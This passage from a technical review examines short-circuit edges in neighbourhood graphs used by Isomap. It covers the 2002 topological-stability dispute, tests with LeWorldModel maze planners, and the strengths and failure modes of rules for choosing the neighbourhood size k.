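The best-known dispute about short-circuit edges took place in January 2002, just over a year after *Science* published Isomap. In *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, Balasubramanian and Schwartz argued that the method's basic idea was old and its new component unreliable. They warned that even one short-circuit edge could alter many distances and produce a drastically wrong layout. Schwartz had worked since the 1980s on flattening the brain's folded surface using geodesic distances and multidimensional scaling. In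 that work, researchers check by hand that the two banks of a fold, which nearly touch, are not linked. Isomap replaces this check with an automatic rule that links points separated by a short straight-line distance.

They called Isomap "topologically unstable" and demonstrated the problem with the original Isomap code and data. On the clean Swiss roll, with 1,000 points and a radius graph with ε = 5, Isomap laid the sheet out correctly. They then added Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation equal to 2% of the shortest side of the box enclosing the data. With ε still at 5, the layout folded over on itself, and points from different parts of the sheet were placed close together. Noise of 1% also caused failures, although they had not systematically studied when these occurred.

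Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford replied that the failure came from keeping ε at 5. With the same level of noise, Isomap laid the roll out correctly for ε between 4.3 and 4.6, and their figure caption reports reasonable results from 3.5 to 4.6. The largest workable ε on the clean data was 6.2, so the noise had lowered this limit by about a quarter, to just below 5.

Isomap's developers pointed out that brain flattening starts from a triangulated mesh, which already specifies which points are connected, whereas Isomap receives only a collection of points and has to infer the connections. This difference answers the charge that Isomap merely repeated earlier work, but it also makes short-circuit edges a greater danger for Isomap than for a method that starts from a checked mesh.

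The two sides also measured noise differently. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford put the standard deviation at about 7.5% of the branch separation. Theirs is the more informative measure. Rolling a longer sheet more tightly into the same box would narrow the gap between turns and make short circuits more likely, but noise measured against the box would look the same. The two percentages imply that the gap was about 27% of the box's shortest side, so the results can be converted from one measure to the other:

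| Noise level | Share of the branch separation | Share of the box's shortest side | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' smaller example | about 4% | 1% | some failures, not studied systematically |
| Critics' main example | about 7.5% | 2% | fails at ε = 5, works at ε = 4.3 to 4.6 |
| Tolerance with 1,000 points | about 12% | about 3% | highest noise at which a suitable ε can be found |
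| Tolerance with 2,000 points | about 20% | about 5% | highest noise at which a suitable ε can be found |

The reply also reported that Isomap could handle much more noise in the face images from the original article, up to 70% of each pixel's standard deviation across the clean images. This figure is not comparable with the 12% for the Swiss roll, because it does not measure how close distant parts of the face manifold come to each other. Independent noise in 4,096 pixels also disturbs the choice of neighbours far less than noise in three dimensions, for the reason given in the previous section.

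### What each side established

Balasubramanian and Schwartz showed that a value of ε that works on clean data can fail badly after a small amount of noise is added. They also claimed that the method itself is unstable, but a test at one value of ε does not establish that. The reply showed that the same noise was harmless at a value only 8% smaller.

The critics' objection that the right neighbourhood size depends on the unknown manifold was stronger. The reply described a procedure for finding a range of sizes at which the layout fits the graph distances well, and this procedure gave suitable values for both the clean and the noisy roll. But everyone in the dispute could see whether a layout had folded because they knew what a correctly flattened Swiss roll looks like, whereas activations of unknown shape have no known correct layout to compare with.

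The reported tolerances do not solve this problem, because they are fractions of the branch separation. A researcher who does not know how close distant parts of the manifold come to each other cannot tell whether the noise is 5% or 25% of that gap. The figures also come from a single shape, a sheet with 1,000 or 2,000 points. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford expected the tolerance to be higher with more points or less curvature, which implies a lower tolerance for the small sets of concepts that researchers often study in language models.

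Both sides agreed that shrinking the neighbourhood has limits. Balasubramanian and Schwartz objected that very small neighbourhoods break the graph into pieces, and the reply left the problem of high noise, where smaller neighbourhoods no longer help, to future research. *Contagion Dynamics for Manifold Learning* (2020) explains that in sparse, noisy data, every ε large enough to cover the manifold may also be large enough to cause short circuits, so no suitable value exists. Gashler and Martinez point to a harder case, in which a point's closest neighbour lies across the gap, so even k = 1 produces a false edge.

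### Does more data help?

The higher tolerance with 2,000 points depends on choosing a smaller ε for the larger sample. If ε stays the same, more data can lower the tolerance. *Spectral Connectivity Analysis* (2008) tests this with two points whose true distance along a curve is 3.46 and whose straight-line distance is only 0.6. The noise level stays at 0.09 and ε at 0.1 while the sample grows from 600 to 2,000 and then 4,000 points. The graph distance is close to 3.46 when the sample is small enough, but with more points the estimates spread out between 3.46 and 0.6. As the sample grows, noise is more likely to place points in the gap, and eventually a chain of them crosses it.

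The same work finds that small disturbances of the data change graph distances in an all-or-nothing way, with the relative changes falling into two separate groups. This is the pattern to expect if some disturbances create a short circuit and others do not.

Balasubramanian and Schwartz had also complained that the theory gave no way to compute safe neighbourhood sizes for noisy data. The reply sketched a correction for noise of limited size. Trosset and Priebe (2026), in *Learning Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs, Part 1*, extend the convergence argument to points in a thin tube around the manifold. They study networks whose nodes have hidden positions on a manifold, and estimate those positions from the pattern of links. As the network grows, the largest error in the estimated positions shrinks towards zero, and the graph distances approach the true ones.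 The result therefore covers noise that fades as data accumulate, but not noise that stays the same however many points there are, as in *Spectral Connectivity Analysis*.

*Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) notes that graphs built from noisy samples often contain short-circuit edges, and it finds that deleting edges above a certain length does not reliably separate these false edges from correct ones. A false edge can be shorter than a correct edge in a sparse part of the same graph.

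## What happens in a trained network whose true layout is known?

A researcher can tell false edges from correct ones only where the true layout is known, as in a simulated maze. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, built neighbourhood graphs from the activations of a network trained on simulated mazes and used graph distances to steer an agent. The simulator records the agent's position in every image, so they could draw each edge on the floor plan and see whether it went through a wall. With edges through walls in the graph, the agent reached distant goals much less often.

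### The TwoRoom task

LeWorldModel is a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. Its encoder turns a camera image into an activation of 192 numbers, and its predictor computes the next activation from recent ones and a proposed action. The planner samples 300 action sequences, predicts the final activation of each, keeps the 30 whose final activations are closest to that of a goal image, and samples new sequences similar to those 30. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out a plan of 25 steps, and the planner starts again.

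In TwoRoom, a dot moves through two rooms joined by a single doorway. The image depends only on the dot's two coordinates, so the activations for all possible images should form a surface. The dot cannot enter the wall, so the surface has a gap along the wall except at the doorway. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) points out that two places on opposite sides of the wall can be close together even though getting from one to the other requires a long detour. The reference distance is therefore the length, in pixels, of the shortest path the dot can take.

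LeWorldModel's standard planner uses squared straight-line distance to judge how close an activation is to the goal. You and colleagues compared this measure with walking distance by placing the dot at 1,882 positions on a grid. For one goal they examined closely, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole floor. Some regions far from a goal had a lower straight-line distance than the places around them, and the agent got stuck there. In one failed run, it stopped beside the doorway with 83 pixels still to walk, at a position among the closest 3% to the goal by straight-line distance.

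The network's activations still contained the dot's position. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained the same design and found that a linear formula applied to the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the dot's coordinates. But when You and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most, the floor plan appeared folded over on itself. Most of the straight-line distance apparently comes from the surface bending in directions other than those that encode position. An Isomap layout with k = 8 unfolded the two rooms, and its distances had a correlation of 0.81 with distances on the floor, compared with 0.32 for a layout fitted to the straight-line distances.

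### Planning with graph distances

You et al. then replaced the straight-line distance with a graph distance and left the network and the search procedure unchanged. Their graph has 5,000 nodes, each the activation of one image from a different recorded episode. It uses the mutual rule with k = 15 and straight-line edge lengths. If the graph has several components, the method repeatedly adds the shortest edge between two of them until the graph is connected. This removes infinite distances but may add a false edge. Dijkstra's algorithm then fills a table with the distances between all pairs of nodes.

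The goal and the predicted activations are not nodes, so the method links each to its four nearest nodes. This gives 16 possible routes from a prediction to the goal, and the method takes the length of the shortest as the distance. It uses the straight-line distance only when that is no longer than the distance from either activation to its 15th-nearest node.

In every TwoRoom test, the start and the goal were in different rooms, so every route had to go through the doorway. The goal was an image recorded 25, 50 or 75 steps after the start, and the agent had twice that many steps to reach it. At 75 steps, the success rate rose from 27.3% with straight-line distance to 94.6% with graph distance. At 25 steps, it rose from 91.4% to 99.8%.

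The method also raised success rates at the farthest goals in the three other tasks. In Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm, success rose from 80.6% to 100%. In Cube, where a gripper moves a cube, it rose from 34.8% to 50.6%. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, it rose from 12.8% to 27.9%.

Two further tests indicate that the gain in TwoRoom comes from measuring along the surface. The first kept the nodes but filled the table with straight-line distances, and success at 75 steps was only 41.3%. The second replaced the network's predictions with exact ones from the simulator. On 100 start–goal pairs, graph distance then solved every pair at 75 steps, while straight-line distance solved 19%.

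### Changing k and the number of nodes

On one set of 100 pairs, You and colleagues varied the neighbourhood size and the number of nodes. They counted an edge as a shortcut through the wall if the walking distance between its endpoints was more than 80 pixels.

| Nodes | k | Success at 25 steps | Success at 75 steps | Edges through the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 100.0% | 96.0% | none |
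| 5,000 | 10 | 99.7% | 98.0% | none |
| 5,000 | 15 | 100.0% | 95.7% | none |
| 5,000 | 30 | 100.0% | 69.3% | yes |
| 5,000 | 60 | 95.3% | 45.0% | yes |
| 2,500 | 15 | 100.0% | 73.3% | one |
| 1,250 | 15 | 100.0% | 64.3% | yes |
| 625 | 15 | 100.0% | 57.0% | yes |
| straight-line distance | – | 91.3% | 23.7% | – |

The five graphs that did badly at 75 steps are the same five that have edges through the wall. The success rate hardly changes between k = 5 and k = 15, then drops by 26 points at k = 30. One would expect a sudden drop once edges become longer than the branch separation.

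Raising k and removing nodes both lengthen the edges. Halving the nodes and doubling k widen the neighbourhoods by about the same factor, and they gave similar results (73.3% and 69.3%). Quartering the nodes did less damage than quadrupling k (64.3% against 45.0%), perhaps because the graph with quadrupled k can have 16 times as many edges, and therefore many more that pass through the wall.

Goals 25 steps away were almost unaffected. If the start and the goal are in different rooms but only 25 steps apart, both are probably near the doorway, so an edge through a distant part of the wall does not shorten the route.

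The graph with 2,500 nodes had a single false edge and a success rate 22 points below that of the full graph. You et al. caution that this comparison does not isolate the edge's effect, because removing half the nodes also changes how well the graph covers the rooms, where goals attach to it and which other edges it has. Deleting only that edge and rerunning the same pairs would be a more direct test.

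### Two false edges at the default setting

The best evidence that individual edges do harm comes from a graph with the default 5,000 nodes and k = 15. You and colleagues trained the network twice more from different random seeds and built three graphs for each of the three networks, one for each set of 100 pairs. One graph for the third network had two edges through the wall, out of at most about 37,500. Success at 75 steps was 69% on that graph's pairs and between 93% and 98% on the other eight sets.

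For 33 of the 100 pairs, the shortest path in this graph used the false edges. The agent succeeded on 16% of these pairs and on 96% of the other 67. On the affected pairs, the places in the starting room closest to the goal by graph distance are where the false edges begin, and an agent that goes there faces a wall.

The network, graph and k are the same for both groups of pairs, so they can't explain the difference. The 33 pairs may well have been harder, since a hole in the wall shortens the route most for places far from the doorway. But the other two networks solved at least 93% of the same 100 pairs, so they must have solved more than three quarters of these 33, and difficulty alone can't explain a success rate of 16%.

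The default setting caused no such problem in the first network, so a value of k that is safe in one network can produce false edges in another with the same design and training data.

### Where the neighbourhood size mattered less

The graph was still useful with false edges. All five damaged graphs in the table beat straight-line distance at 75 steps, including the one with k = 60. A planner only has to rank the places the agent could reach in the next 25 steps, so it can succeed even if many of the longer distances are wrong.

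In the other three tasks, varying k from 5 to 60 or cutting the number of nodes to a half or a quarter did not change the success rate by more than chance could explain. Only cutting the number to 625 had a clear effect, lowering success by 6.7 points on the nearer goals in Cube and by 8.0 points on the farther goals in PushT. TwoRoom is the only one of the four tasks with a wall between neighbouring places, which probably makes it the most vulnerable to slightly longer edges.

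You and colleagues also tried the union rule on the default nodes. The longest edge in TwoRoom grew from 29 to 47 pixels of walking distance, while success at 75 steps went from 95.7% to 94.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The Spearman correlation between graph distance and physical distance was 0.94 in TwoRoom and changed by at most 0.02 in any task. The union rule made edges longer but put none through the wall, since 47 pixels is well below the 80 that define a shortcut. The small change in correlation therefore can't be used to estimate how much a false edge would lower it.

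The success rates are hard to compare with those of other studies because they depend heavily on how the experimenter picks the goals. When Singh ran the released LeWorldModel network with its standard planner on 50 episodes and changed only how the goal was chosen, success fell from 84% to 8%. The comparisons between graphs avoid this problem because they use the same pairs.

### Larger mazes

A second study with known layouts, *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect of k, though its graphs were much denser. It also used LeWorldModel, but its agent aims at a node a few moves ahead on the shortest path to the goal. Its graph for PointMaze-Medium, a maze with several corridors, has about 199,000 nodes. The graph links consecutive frames of each recording, and each node to its 10 nearest neighbours, except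 any farther away than a typical five-step move.

None of the 994,834 neighbour edges in this graph crosses a wall. Changing k to 5 or 20 made little difference to the success rate, but removing all the neighbour edges cut it from 86% to 6%. The range of k was narrow for a graph of 199,000 nodes. As a proportion of nodes, 20 neighbours out of 199,000 is 30 times smaller than 15 out of 5,000, so these tests probably never reached the neighbourhood sizes at which edges begin to cross walls.

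Sakib and colleagues also rebuilt the 5,000-node graph of You and colleagues and tested it in three mazes. At the farthest goals, it solved 99% of pairs in TwoRoom and 100% in PointMaze-Medium, but only 24% in the larger PointMaze-Large. In PointMaze-Large, 9.51% of the graph's edges were longer than 95% of real five-step moves, compared with 0.41% in PointMaze-Medium. The longest edge in PointMaze-Large covered 22.8 maze units, while 95% of real five-step moves covered about one unit or less.

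Sakib and colleagues' own method solved 76% of the same pairs in PointMaze-Large, and the standard planner solved 10%. This fits the idea that 5,000 nodes are too few for a large maze. It is weaker evidence than the TwoRoom tests because the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, and the two methods differ in how they plan as well as in their graphs.

Sakib and colleagues also tested an earlier method that resembles a radius graph but joins two states if a trained network estimates that the agent can get from one to the other quickly. In PointMaze-Medium, most of these estimates were close to 24.6, so a threshold of 16 admitted none of the candidate edges, 24 admitted 0.2% of them, and 32 admitted all of them. The agent reached none of the farthest goals. They had trained the network only briefly and expect longer training to reduce the problem.

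Their results on PushT show that a graph can match a known layout better and still be worse for planning. The rebuilt graph of You and colleagues put block positions in the correct order of distance from the goal 71.5% of the time, against 64.9% for the graph of Sakib and colleagues. But at 150 steps, planning with the rebuilt graph succeeded in only 11% of runs, against 71% with the other. About two thirds of the steps on its routes joined images from different recordings in which the block's position differed by more than 15 pixels, with no recorded push between the two positions.

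## How should neighbourhood size be chosen?

Cross-validation, the usual way to tune a setting such as k, does not work for graph distances. Researchers using it fit a method to part of the data and keep the value that best predicts the rest. The review *Manifold learning* (2023) explains that graph distances have no criterion to validate against, because the true distances are unknown. The usual substitutes check whether a graph, or a layout made from it, is consistent with the data.

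Convergence results describe how the neighbourhood size k should grow with the sample, but they give little help in choosing a value for a given data set. *Estimation of Conformal Metrics* (2026) shows that graph distances among n points converge to geodesic distances if k is about √(n log n). Taken literally, this gives k = 207 for the 5,000-node TwoRoom graph, which already had edges through the wall at k = 30.

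### The smallest k that connects the graph

The simplest rule is to raise k until a path joins every pair of points. *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (2026) starts Isomap at k = 5 and doubles k until the graph is connected. This can overshoot, since if k = 21 is enough, doubling leads to 40. *Geometry matters* (2025), a study of neural-network embeddings, varies k between 5 and 10 because no value below 5 connected all its graphs.

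The rule makes every distance finite while keeping edges short. It works well on an evenly sampled curve without noise. For the six points on the letter C, it selects k = 2, the only value that gives the right distance between the ends. The selected k tends to be small because random neighbourhood graphs become connected quite suddenly when k reaches the order of log n, as *Bracketing Uncertainty in Clustering Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

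The weakness is that a handful of points can determine k for all the others. Pranjić, Koloski and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts*, built graphs from the embeddings of 7,532 newsgroup posts, using cosine distance and the union rule:

| k | Connected components | Posts outside the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,505 | 7,316 |
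| 2 | 49 | 190 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

At k = 4, five posts form a separate component. Each must have the other four as its nearest neighbours, so they are probably near-duplicates. Raising k to 5 connects them to the rest of the graph, but it also adds about 5,600 edges, nearly all elsewhere.

The same thing can happen with activations. If a researcher treats the activations from 30 prompts per year as separate points, and each year's points form a tight group, then a graph with k below 30 won't connect the years. Averaging each year's activations before building the graph avoids this.

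Isolated points cause more trouble in mutual graphs and radius graphs than under the union rule, which always links an outlier to its own nearest neighbours. In the radius graph for the same posts, only two posts remained unattached when ε was 5% below the smallest value that connected the graph. Raising ε enough to attach them increased the number of edges from 636,040 to 1,009,318.

A graph can also become connected through an edge in the wrong place. Suppose points lie one unit apart along a C-shaped curve, except for a gap of 3 units in the middle, and the two ends are 2 units apart. As ε grows, the graph first becomes connected at ε = 2, through an edge between the ends. The points on either side of the gap are then the farthest apart in the graph, although they are only 3 units apart on the curve.

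Some researchers keep k small and join the disconnected pieces of the graph in a separate step. *Armillary* (2026), which maps stars by their spectra, links each smaller piece to the largest one by the shortest possible edge, much as You and colleagues did in their mazes. This avoids adding thousands of edges to attach a few points, but on the C-shaped curve it would add the same false edge between the ends.

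Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, compared increasing k with adding the shortest joining edges on 1,000 points in six separate clusters, where the graph was connected only for k above 63. Adding edges gave better pictures with three of the five methods they tried, but a larger k was clearly better with Isomap. They judged the pictures by how well they preserved neighbours, so the comparison is little evidence of how accurate the distances were. Distances between separate clusters also can't be checked against the length of a path along a manifold, because no such path exists.

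Pranjić and colleagues propose adding the points one at a time and linking each new point to its k nearest predecessors. The resulting graph is always connected, and they found it useful, with small k, for clustering texts. But it is unsuitable for measuring distances, because early points are linked however far apart they are. With k = 5, the sixth point is linked to all of the first five. If the points are years added in random order, the graph probably contains edges that span decades.

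### Residual variance and the largest component

In their reply to *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford recommended running Isomap at many neighbourhood sizes and plotting two quantities. One is the share of points outside the largest connected component, which Isomap leaves out of its layout. The other is the residual variance,

1 − R²,

where R is the Pearson correlation, over all pairs of points, between graph distance and straight-line distance in the layout. The residual variance is 0 if the layout reproduces the graph distances exactly. A suitable neighbourhood size keeps both quantities low.

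On the Swiss roll without noise, both are close to zero for ε between about 3.5 and 6.2. Below this range, many points drop out of the largest component, and the fit for the remaining points gets worse. Above it, short-circuit edges join the turns of the roll, and the distances no longer fit in a plane. With noise, the residual variance is at most 0.01 for ε between 3.5 and 4.6, but it is 0.25 at the critics' value of 5.

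A residual variance of 0.25 is obviously too high when slightly smaller values of ε give 0.01. Someone who had tried only one value of ε might accept it, because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. *Estimating degrees of freedom in motor systems* uses the same pair of curves to set its Isomap parameters.

The procedure works on the Swiss roll because only the correct distances fit perfectly in two dimensions. Residual variance measures how well a layout fits the graph distances, whether or not those distances are correct. If the graph links every pair of points, graph distances equal straight-line distances, and Isomap reduces to ordinary linear scaling. For a curve that lies in a plane, such as the letter C, the two-dimensional layout then fits exactly, giving a residual variance of 0 that a correct graph can at best match.

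Loops are more awkward because even the correct graph can leave some residual variance in two dimensions. Consider many points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with each linked to the next. Two points separated by an angle θ are θ apart around the circle and 2·sin(θ/2) apart in a straight line. With θ spread evenly between 0 and π, the correlation between the two distances is 0.979, which gives a residual variance of 0.04.

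If one edge is missing, the loop becomes a chain whose distances fit exactly on a straight line, so the residual variance drops to 0. This can happen at small ε when the loop has one gap wider than the others. A researcher who chose ε by minimising residual variance would then choose a broken colour wheel over a complete one.

The opposite mistake is also easy to miss. A false edge that joins the ends of a line turns it into a loop, so the residual variance is again only 0.04, even though the correlation with the true distances falls from 1 to 0.61.

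On some manifolds, even correct distances leave a large residual variance. Euler proved in 1777 that no flat map preserves all distances on a sphere, as Trosset and Büyükbaş note. If a model's activations for cities were arranged on a globe, accurate graph distances would fit a plane poorly, and a graph with false edges might fit it better. Adding dimensions to the layout improves the fit, but the researcher has to choose how many to use before knowing the manifold's shape.

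### Trustworthiness

Another approach is to choose the k whose layout best preserves each point's neighbours. Venna and Kaski measure this with a score called trustworthiness. For every point i, take the m nearest points in the layout. Some of these may not be among the m nearest points in the original data, and the score counts them as intruders. If an intruder j is the r(i, j)-th nearest point to i in the original data, its penalty is r(i, j) − m. For N points, the score is

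1 − 2/(N·m·(2N − 3m − 1)) × (sum of all penalties).

A score of 1 means there are no intruders. The score's m need not equal the graph's k. A companion score, continuity, penalises the reverse error, in which original neighbours end up far apart in the layout.

For each method with a neighbourhood size k, Venna and Kaski tried values from 4 to 20 and kept the result with the highest trustworthiness score. Choi and Weber (2026) chose k for Isomap in the same way in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. The score suits visualisations, where Venna and Kaski argue that an analyst typically looks at the ten or so points around a point of interest.

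Trustworthiness detects short circuits poorly because it takes its original neighbours from straight-line distances, and a short-circuit edge joins points that are close in a straight line. If the edge pulls those points together in the layout, the score may count them as correctly placed neighbours.

The other reason is that a short circuit can change distances across the whole data set while changing the neighbours of only a few points. Suppose a false edge joins the ends of a line of 1,000 points, and Isomap draws the result as a circle. With m = 10, only the five points nearest each end gain intruders, for a total of 30 intruders. Even if each had the largest possible penalty, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.997, although the edge shortens a quarter of all distances.

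Most other scores share this limitation. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) notes that almost all existing measures of layout quality are based on preserving local structure. One remedy is to add a global score. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) uses Shepard goodness, the rank correlation between distances in the data and distances in the layout. This score can detect a distorted layout, but if the distances in the data are straight-line distances, it is highest when a spiral is left rolled up and penalises a layout that correctly unrolls it.

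*Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters* also points out that earlier work compared layouts with the noisy data themselves. A layout can then score well by reproducing the noise.

Choosing k by how well an embedding preserves neighbours has another drawback, according to *Manifold learning*, because the selected value depends on the embedding algorithm. Two algorithms could therefore lead to different values of k for the same points. A study that needs only the graph distances would have to compute an embedding just to choose k.

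### Neighbourhoods that adapt to the data

A single k may be too large for one part of a manifold and too small for another. Adaptive methods give each point its own neighbourhood, usually according to the local density or the local direction of the manifold.

The continuous k-nearest-neighbour graph, which Berry and Sauer introduced in *Consistent Manifold Representation for Topological Data Analysis* (2016), adapts to density. It joins points x and y if

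distance(x, y) < t·√(dₖ(x)·dₖ(y)),

where dₖ is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour and t is a constant that the researcher chooses. The permitted edges are therefore longer where data are sparse.

The formula is stricter than the union rule about edges from isolated points. If an outlier has dₖ = 10 and a point in a dense region has dₖ = 0.1, then at t = 1 the formula joins them only if they are less than 1 unit apart, whereas the union rule would allow an edge of up to 10 units. In a uniformly sparse region, however, both dₖ values are large, and edges can still join different branches. Berry and Sauer's theory concerns the components and loops of an unweighted graph, not distances.

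Another group of methods enlarges each neighbourhood while the density inside it stays roughly constant. In a test with 5,000 points, *Density Estimation via Binless Multidimensional Integration* (2024) found that such a method chose far fewer neighbours in sparse regions than in dense ones. This limits the long edges that a fixed k produces in sparse regions.

*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) alternates between enlarging the neighbourhoods and estimating the number of dimensions. In its example, noise makes the data look two-dimensional at small scales, and the estimate falls to one as the neighbourhoods grow. Larger neighbourhoods also help with graph distances, because noise inflates short edges the most. But the method stops enlarging a neighbourhood when it detects a change in density, and a nearby branch with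 similar density may not produce one until the neighbourhood has already reached it.

Choosing a separate neighbourhood size for each point doesn't always make much difference. *A general framework for adaptive nonparametric dimensionality reduction* (2025) compared separate sizes with a single k equal to their median, using an embedding method other than Isomap. The two embeddings of a set of handwritten digits looked very similar.

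Some methods choose neighbourhood size based on the shape of the manifold. *Adaptive Neighboring Selection Algorithm Based on Curvature Prediction in Manifold Learning* (2017) sets each point's k according to the estimated curvature and tests this approach in Isomap. The evaluation relies partly on residual variance, so it has the weaknesses described above.

*Topological Stability* (2019) estimates the local plane from each point and its two nearest neighbours, then accepts further neighbours according to their distance and their angle to the plane. This addresses short circuits directly, since an edge between two turns of a spiral is nearly perpendicular to the curve. However, noise makes the plane hard to estimate. In the earlier example, where noise adds 3 to every squared distance, a correct edge of true length 1 has a measured length of 2 and points 60° away from the curve. A plane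 based on such edges mostly reflects the noise.

Iterated Adaptive Neighborhoods, which *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) uses to analyse a neural network, needs no preset neighbourhood size. It starts with the Gabriel graph, which joins two points if the ball whose diameter is the line segment between them contains no other point. It then repeatedly removes edges that are inconsistent with a smoother estimate of each point's neighbourhood. This removal is essential because the Gabriel graph joins adjacent turns of a clean spiral, as the space between them is empty.

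Adaptive methods also differ in whether they rescale distances. *Kernel Scaling for Manifold Learning and Classification* (2017) warns that using a separate scale for each point may deform the geometry. This happens when a method divides distances by the local scale, which makes sparse and dense stretches look equally long. A graph avoids the problem if it uses the local scale only to select edges and keeps their original lengths.

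### Sweeping k

A researcher can compute the distances for many values of k and look for a range in which the distances hardly change, instead of looking for one best value. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford defended Isomap on these grounds in 2002.

Two studies of neural networks tried a range of neighbourhood sizes. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) tested several values of ε and k in pilot experiments and adopted k-NN graphs because their results were more stable. One reason may be that radius graphs gain edges quickly as ε grows. In the newsgroup data, raising ε 5% above the smallest value that connects the graph increased the number of edges by 61%. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) varied k from 1% to 15% of the number of points. Its curvature-based measure stayed fairly stable or fell as k increased to 5%, and the paper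 warns that larger neighbourhoods stop being local.

A sweep over k can measure change by dividing each distance at k + 1 by the same distance at k. This ratio is more informative than the share of pairs whose distance changes. When Choo and colleagues raised k from 15 to 16 on a Swiss roll of 4,000 points, 73% of the shortest paths needed updating, because new edges keep cutting small corners. Under the union rule, the ratio never exceeds 1. Corner-cutting and noise lower most ratios slightly, whereas a new short circuit lowers some of them a great deal. In the six-point example, the ratio for the two ends is 0.48 when k rises from 2 to 3.

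Stable distances can still be wrong. In the same example, the distance between the ends stays at its false value for k = 3, 4 and 5, so choosing k from the longest stable range gives the wrong distance. Under the union rule, an edge that enters the graph at some k remains at every larger k, and once one false edge has bridged a gap, others beside it change the distances little. At the largest k, graph distances equal straight-line distances and cannot change. If a point's nearest neighbour lies across the gap, the error is present from k = 1 and the sweep shows no drop.

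A sudden drop in distances as k increases is not enough to tell whether the smaller or the larger k is right. If the samples of a colour wheel leave a wide gap between two hues, the graph is an open chain at small k and closes into a loop at larger k. Distances across the gap then fall sharply because the graph has become correct.

A sweep is therefore most useful for finding the values of k at which distances change abruptly, so the researcher can inspect the edges responsible. The sweep should be repeated for each model and layer, because k = 15 produced false edges in one TwoRoom network but not in another.

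The cost is small for typical sets of concepts. With 100 points, a computer can calculate all distances at every k within seconds. For larger sets, one can sort each point's neighbours once and update the distances as edges enter the graph. Choo and colleagues timed complete searches for the k with the lowest residual variance, on four data sets of 2,500 to 4,000 points:

| Data | Range of k | Recomputing each time | Updating |
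|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 5–50 | 580 s | 142 s |
| Swiss roll | 5–50 | 635 s | 403 s |
| Handwritten digits | 7–60 | 692 s | 305 s |
| Medical documents | 9–70 | 776 s | 314 s |

The Swiss roll gains least because so many of its paths change at each step. A faster first check is to run Dijkstra's algorithm from only a few starting nodes. Using 50 of 5,000 nodes takes about 1% of the computation needed for all of them, and it reveals any false edge that shortens many paths.

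### Choosing k by agreement with the reference

Researchers who choose the k that gives the highest correlation with the calendar or the colour wheel cannot then use that correlation as evidence that the model follows that layout, because they chose k to maximise it.

If many activations are evenly spaced along a C-shaped curve whose ends are close together but not joined, the graph is a line at small k. At a larger k, an edge of negligible length joins the ends and the graph becomes a ring. A researcher who expects a timeline would choose the small k, one who expects a colour wheel would choose the larger k, and both would report a correlation of 1 from the same activations.

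Choosing k on half of the points and testing it on the other half would not prevent this, because both halves have the same opening between their ends. Holding out data guards against fitting chance patterns, but here the choice of k determines the shape. The researcher can instead fix k by a rule that ignores the reference, or report the correlation for every k tested. A significance test would have to repeat the selection of k on each set of shuffled data.

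The objection does not apply when the aim is to perform a task. A maze planner's success rate can be measured directly, so one can choose k using some start-goal pairs and measure success on others. *Manifold learning* likewise notes that cross-validation can still be used when some of the data have labels to predict.

### What information each rule uses

| Rule | Information used | Error it can miss |
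|---|---|---|
| Smallest connecting k | whether a path joins every pair | a connecting edge in the wrong place |
| Residual variance and largest component | how well graph distances fit a layout with a chosen number of dimensions | a wrong graph that fits the layout well |
| Trustworthiness | each point's straight-line neighbours, in the data and in the layout | a false edge between points that are close in a straight line |
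| Adaptive neighbourhoods | local density, curvature or direction | a jump across a sparse region, or a direction hidden by noise |
| Sweep | graph distances at many values of k | a false edge present throughout the stable range |
| Agreement with the reference | the known order or distances | any error that improves the agreement |

All these rules except agreement with the reference use only the positions of the data points, so they can fail together when those positions are misleading, as on the C-shaped curve with a gap in the middle. In that case, the smallest connecting ε adds the false edge, and the resulting chain fits a straight line almost perfectly, so the residual variance is also close to zero. More samples from the missing stretch would reveal the mistake. For a model's activations, those samples would come from prompts written for the values in between, if the concept has any.

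## Can false edges be found and removed?

Software can find most false edges when the data points are dense, but it is much less reliable on small sets of concepts. The available methods look for edges that do not fit the rest of the graph. They cannot determine whether an edge that closes a loop is false, because a true loop and a false one can produce the same graph.

### Deleting long edges

Deleting the longest edges is unreliable when density varies. Suppose a model's activations for consecutive years lie one unit apart before 1950 and 0.1 units apart afterwards, and the later part of the curve folds back to within 0.5 units of itself. A false edge across the fold is half as long as the correct edges before 1950. Any length cut-off that removes it also removes those correct edges, leaving the points before 1950 isolated.

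Dividing each edge's length by the typical length of nearby edges corrects for differences in density. But a few outliers can still form a chain of ordinary-length edges across a gap in the data, as Brevdo (2011) points out in *Efficient Representations of Signals in Nonlinear Signal Processing*.

Saidi and colleagues tested the length rule on ten simulated shapes and set the cut-off by hand for each. On a pair of crescents, the rule removed 98.6% of the false edges and 0.1% of the correct ones. On a noisy Swiss roll, it removed only 40% of the false edges. On two neighbouring paraboloids, it removed 27% of the false edges and 35% of the correct ones, which is worse than deleting edges at random.

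### Counting shortest paths

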